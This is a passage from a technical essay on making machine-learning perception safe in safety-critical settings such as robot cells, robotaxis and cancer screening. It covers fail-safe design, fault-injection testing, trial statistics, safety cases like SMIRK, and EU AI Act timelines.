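Cancer screening allows a slower kind of handover, in which software decides the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. The software clears the 6,000 scans it is most confident about and misses three cancers among them. If radiologists find 90% of the other 57 cancers, the programme finds about 51. It would have found 54 if radiologists had read every scan and found 90% of all the cancers. To match that, they would need to find about 95% of the cancers in the remaining scans.

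That may be possible, since the radiologists have 60% fewer scans to read and cancers are more than twice as common among the scans that remain. But the software has also removed the easy scans, so the radiologists' past accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the rest. Someone should also read a random sample of the cleared scans, because otherwise nobody will learn of the three missed cancers until the patients fall ill.

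### Ending the safe state

One of Waymo's November recalls concerns a car that left a safe state too early. On May 8, 2026, the car stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signaled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline.

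The car recognised the officer and responded correctly, but then wrongly drove on once it could no longer detect the reason for waiting. A system should leave a safe state only when it has positive evidence that the danger is over, such as a wave from the officer, or the officer's departure followed by working signals. Likewise, the arm in the robot cell must stay in its safe state if the system loses track of a worker.

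*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows a machine to resume work only after the original problem is resolved and its permission to operate is renewed. Who renews it can depend on the cause. The controller can renew it after a single blurred image, once it has enough clear ones, but a person should inspect the cell after a sensor fault or a near miss. California's motor vehicle department must now approve Waymo's return to the state's freeways, and it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

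Rapid switching is another problem. Suppose the arm slows down whenever the confidence score falls below 0.90, and five successive images score 0.91, 0.89, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.91. With a single threshold, the arm changes speed four times in half a second, which wears out the brakes and makes its movement hard for people nearby to predict. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for leaving the cautious state than for entering it. If the arm slows below 0.90 but speeds up only after ten images in a row above 0.97, it slows at the second image and stays slow for the other three.

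The controller should also limit automatic restarts. If the arm has stopped three times in ten minutes, for example, it could stay still until somebody finds out why. Frequent stops can mean that a lamp is failing or the lens is getting dirty, even if each stop seemed to resolve itself. When many machines have stopped together, they should not all restart at once. After the power cut, Waymo brought its parked cars back to their depots in waves, which kept them from adding to the traffic.

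### When someone forces rejections on purpose

An attacker can easily stop any fail-safe system. Covering a camera takes less skill than fooling a recogniser, and a working check will then reject every image. The designer cannot prevent this by ignoring repeated rejections or lowering the threshold after the tenth, because an attacker who wanted a wrong answer accepted would cause ten rejections first.

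The fallback must also be at least as hard to fool as the recogniser. If the face-recognition door accepts a badge alone whenever its camera fails, a thief with a stolen badge can get in by covering the camera with tape. The door could require a guard or a second form of identification after a rejection, while still opening freely from the inside. In the robot cell, forced rejections would only stop production, so a locked cover over the camera and a record of who was nearby may be enough.

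A fleet's weak point is its shared pool of helpers. In the example with 20 employees and 30 questions a minute, the queue starts growing once an attacker causes just over ten extra questions a minute. Giving priority to cars that block a junction or an ambulance limits the damage, and so does letting cars park themselves while they wait. But a car that cannot rule out a person in its path must not drive on, however often someone repeats the trick, so people have to stop the attacker.

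Some remedies give attackers new targets. Waymo's message about a regional power cut lets its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation, so a forged message could remove that check across a city. A forged electronic order to clear an area poses a similar risk. The cars need to verify who sent such messages, which should expire automatically after a set time and never override what a car detects at the junction in front of it.

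## Testing the design and arguing that it is safe enough

Even if every part of the robot cell works when tested alone, the arm can still hit somebody, for example because the controller mishandles a late rejection. Engineers therefore test the parts first and then the whole system, and use the results in a written safety argument that an outsider can check.

### A test procedure for the robot cell

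The designer freezes the versions of the detector, thresholds, monitors and controller software before the first test, because a later change to any of them can invalidate earlier results. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) advises leaving the testing to a separate team that collects its own data. The people who trained the detector would probably test it in situations they had already thought of.

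The tests then run in this order:

1. Test the detector alone, on labelled pictures that nobody used for training or calibration. Count missed people separately for each condition, such as crouching or dim light. Then change the background and see whether the answers change, which would mean that the detector relies on the wrong clues.
2. Test the rejection rule at the exact threshold the cell will use. Record how many wrong "empty" answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects.
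3. Test each monitor on pictures that the detector gets wrong, then test all the monitors together, since they may catch the same errors. Record the slowest response as well as the average.
4. Test the fallback without the detector. Send rejections by hand while the arm moves at full speed with its heaviest load, and measure how long it takes to stop. Then try to restart it when it should stay still.
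5. Test the whole chain, injecting faults while the arm moves and a dummy enters the cell.

The last step is necessary because tests on stored pictures overestimate safety. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. For the robot cell, the list might start like this:

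| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Turn the lens out of focus in small steps | At every step, the detector finds the dummy or the arm stops |
| Blocked lens | Cover the lens | The arm stops within 0.9 s |
| Unknown object | Push in a dummy under a tarpaulin | The arm stops |
| Late answer | Hold back the detector's answer past its deadline | The controller treats it as a rejection and brakes |
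| Dead monitor | End the monitor's program, then cut its power | The arm stops, although no alarm arrives |
| Frozen camera | Send an old image again, first with its old number and then with a new one | The arm stops both times |

The second version of the frozen camera test would probably show that the controller can miss a frozen image, because numbering the images does not help if the camera gives each copy a new number. A blinking lamp in the camera's view would let the controller detect the fault.

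Moderate faults can be more dangerous than severe ones. An appearance check will easily detect a covered lens, but a slightly defocused lens may make the detector miss people while the picture still passes the check, as frosted-glass blur did to the runway detector. The tester looks for any range of blur in which the detector misses the dummy and the arm keeps moving.

Failures on unknown objects are the hardest to test for, because the tester has to choose the objects. The National Academies suggest keeping some unfamiliar objects out of training, measuring how detection of them improves as other unfamiliar objects are added to the training, and extrapolating from that trend. The estimate is valid only if the chosen objects resemble those the system will encounter later, which nobody can check before release.

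### Scores that hide the operating point

Researchers often rate monitors by AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account, but the cell runs at only one. Suppose the factory can tolerate the rejection of 1% of right answers, and the designer has two monitors to choose from:

| | AUROC | Errors caught when rejecting 1% of right answers | Errors caught when rejecting 20% of right answers |
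|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.747 | 50% | 60% |
| Monitor B | 0.875 | 5% | 95% |

(The AUROC figures are calculated as if performance changes evenly between the measured points.) Monitor B has the better AUROC but would catch only a tenth as many errors in this factory. Some studies instead report the share of errors caught when the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. This fixes the operating point, but at ten images a second the monitor would still reject a correct answer every two seconds.

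An average can also hide which errors are dangerous. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when the vehicle is close but harmless when it is far away. For the robot cell, a useful test report would have a row for each condition, such as a person standing, crouching, carrying a box or using a wheelchair. Its columns would count misses without consequences, late stops without contact, contact at low speed and contact at full speed.

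A row with few trials can look better than it is. If the test includes only 20 entries by wheelchair users and the detector finds them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

### How many trials without a failure

The 14% comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the designer needs enough trials to make that probability 5% or less:

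n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, n is 299,572. To support the same claim, the designer needs about 474,000 trials in total if one failure occurs and about 630,000 if two occur. If the designer repairs the detector after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different detector.

At ten images a second, a camera records 300,000 images in 8 hours and 20 minutes. But if people enter the cell four times an hour, those images show only about 33 entries, and successive images of one entry are nearly identical. If the detector finds the person in all 33 entries, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 9% of the people who enter. One day of video is therefore far too little to show a miss rate of 1 in 100,000.

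Collecting 300,000 entries in one cell would take 75,000 hours, or more than eight years. A hundred cells could do it in about a month of continuous operation. During that time, the new detector would only record its outputs, while existing safeguards controlled the arm. But the same workers would appear many times, so the number of independent trials would be smaller than the number of entries.

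### What simulation, staged events and component tests can add

Staging rare events saves a lot of time. If workers crouch in one entry out of 1,000, observing 3,000 crouching workers would take three million ordinary entries, but a team can stage 3,000 crouching entries in a few weeks. If the detector misses none of them, its miss rate for crouching workers is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and crouching adds less than one miss per million entries to the total. This assumes that the estimate of how often workers crouch is right and that volunteers crouch the way workers do. The test also doesn't cover events that nobody thought of staging.

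Simulation can produce dangerous events without endangering anybody, but relying on it means assuming that simulated images cause the same errors as real ones. The designer can check this by recreating some of the real tests in the simulator and comparing the failures. Large test counts can be misleading here too, because 300,000 simulated entries built from 50 scenes and ten human figures may contain only a few hundred distinct situations.

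Testing components separately reduces the number of trials needed even more. It takes about 3,000 trials each to show that a camera system and a laser scanner each miss fewer than one person in 1,000. Both would then miss the same person less than once in a million cases. This again assumes that their misses are independent, so the designer also needs to test them together in the situations most likely to defeat both.

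In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues had to make a similar assumption about successive images. They built a real counterpart of the robot cell, with three ceiling cameras and a detector that must stop an arm when a person comes near. On a test set that included deliberately difficult pictures, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They calculated that combining nine successive images would meet their target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 in a million.

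The researchers say that this holds only if the errors are independent, but their own examples suggest that they are not. In one, a person bends down to tie a shoe, which takes much longer than the 0.9 s that nine images cover at ten a second. The calculation also compares a rate per group of images with a limit per hour. With four entries an hour and one group of nine images per entry, even independent errors would cause 1.6 dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, which is above the limit.

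Kurzidem and colleagues chose more camera angles and a conventional motion detector as remedies. A motion detector can catch a crouching worker whom the learned detector misses, but only if the worker is moving.

### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and supports each of the smallest with evidence such as test results. It also lists its assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses this approach.

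Salay and colleagues find a gap between the top-level and bottom-level claims in earlier safety cases. In one of their examples, the top-level claim is that a car will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the bottom-level claim is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. There is no explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

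Their template fills the gap by identifying error patterns that would cause a crash in a particular situation, such as failing to detect an oncoming car in several successive images while waiting to turn left. The safety case then sets limits on how often the situation occurs, how often the error pattern occurs in that situation under each condition, and how often the pattern leads to a crash.

For the robot cell, with invented numbers, people enter four times an hour, and 10% of entries bring somebody within reach of the arm at full speed. The detector misses one in 10,000 of these people for long enough to matter, and half of those misses end in contact. The result is

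4 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00002 contacts per hour

or two in 100,000 hours. An assessor can dispute each factor separately. The designer can also see that slowing the arm during half of the dangerous entries could help as much as halving the detector's miss rate.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They also released the software and data, so outsiders can look for weak points.

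When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the object passes every check. SMIRK is designed for a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

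The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that covers the scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment of a learned component. Its main claim is that the pedestrian recogniser meets its safety requirements within the operating domain. A separate team tested this on 208,884 images:

| | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
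| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector is the weakest part of the design. SMIRK needs it to meet the limit on false detections, but it raised missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. Its requirements say that at most 1% of the groups may have more than one miss, but its results use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

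The overall miss rate of 3.2% is well within the limit of 7%, but it does not show the large increase in missed men. The anomaly detector raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, and the number of missed women from 74 to 87. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, and the training images included no construction workers. The anomaly detector probably treated his unfamiliar clothes as a sign that he was not a pedestrian.

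When the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake, and it keeps ignoring that object in later images. Borg and colleagues chose this design because they judged that needless braking could also be fatal and that the driver could do nothing about it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses. But if the rejected object is a real pedestrian, the rejection cancels braking that the pedestrian detector had correctly triggered.

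The tests with unknown objects are also weak evidence. The simulator supplied five basic shapes, and the final test images used only two of them, cubes and pyramids. SMIRK rejected all of these objects, but real roads have deer, bins and signs, which look much more like people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated counterexamples lack variety.

In the whole-system test, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. The car had about one second before impact, and full braking for most of that time should have slowed it by several metres per second. The paper does not explain why the car barely slowed. An assessor should ask how long the brakes took to respond, which testing the detector alone would not show.

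The requirements need better support. The required accuracy of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the 7% limit on misses. Borg and colleagues checked the accuracy figure in their own tests, but they did not derive either number from an acceptable collision rate. The safety case therefore has the gap that Salay and colleagues describe.

### What standards and laws require

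Most current standards were not written for recognisers. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, the machinery standards mainly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software, and offer little guidance on suitable models, measures or remedies.

In the car industry, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but perceives its surroundings badly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, describes a cycle in which developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose a model, evaluate it and correct its weaknesses. They repeat the cycle until the evidence supports a safety argument, and keep checking that argument after release.

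For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses functional safety and AI, but as a technical report it sets no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when Kurzidem and colleagues wrote. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out the agency's request that applicants define the operating domain and show that the training data covers it, but the paper is guidance, not law.

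Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Makers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum for it.

None of this is binding yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now as follows:

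| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, for example in employment, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Cooley gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason for the first delay.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, only certain parts of the AI Act will now apply directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation, which dates from 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, so the directive still governs a robot cell sold in December 2026.

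The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the definition no longer covers AI used only for purposes like convenience or better performance, but still covers AI whose failure would endanger people. The robot cell's detector is clearly still covered, because its failure would endanger people.

Designers still have duties despite the delays. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that until harmonised standards are available, makers of machines must assess the risks using current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A system sold before the new dates can also come under the AI Act's high-risk rules if its design changes significantly after them.

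### Monitoring after release

Some of the safety case's assumptions, such as which unknown objects will appear, can be tested only in use. The simplest sign of trouble is a rising rejection rate. If the cell normally rejects 2% of images and the rate rises to 3%, 4% and then 6% over three weeks, an engineer should find out why. Lowering the threshold would restore production but hide the cause. An engineer should also investigate a sudden fall in rejections, because a monitor may have stopped working properly.

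Rejection rates don't measure how often the system accepts wrong answers, so human reviewers also need to audit a sample of accepted answers. A random sample is inefficient. If people appear in 1% of images and the detector misses every one of them, about 1% of its "empty" answers are wrong. Reviewers would have to check about 300 of those answers at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

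Auditors should look mainly at the moments when somebody was probably there, such as the seconds after the gate opens or whenever the laser scanner detects something the camera does not. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it may reveal people every sensor missed.

Every new version of the model needs new thresholds, even if it is more accurate. Suppose the old detector's threshold of 0.99 accepted 2,000 of 2,500 "empty" answers, four of them wrong. On a similar set, a new version makes half as many errors overall but gives higher confidence scores, so the same threshold accepts 2,375 answers, 12 of them wrong. Installing the better model without changing the threshold would triple the number of dangerous answers the controller accepts. The designer also has to recheck the monitors, particularly any that use the model's internal values.

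If the factory stores images of every entry, engineers can test the new version on thousands of past entries, including all known failures, in a few hours. They still need new recordings, because repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same test makes the result overstate how well the model works on new entries. The new version can then run beside the old one without controlling the arm, and engineers can examine each disagreement before switching to it.

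Audit findings should lead to changes. The National Academies call for a continuing process in which engineers collect examples of unfamiliar objects, retrain the recogniser and adapt the machine's behaviour to them. Retraining takes time, so the designer also needs to decide before release which findings will stop every cell that uses the same version. One such finding would be that the system accepted an "empty" answer even once while somebody stood within reach of the moving arm. Without such a rule, managers under pressure to deliver could easily dismiss the first near miss as a one-off.
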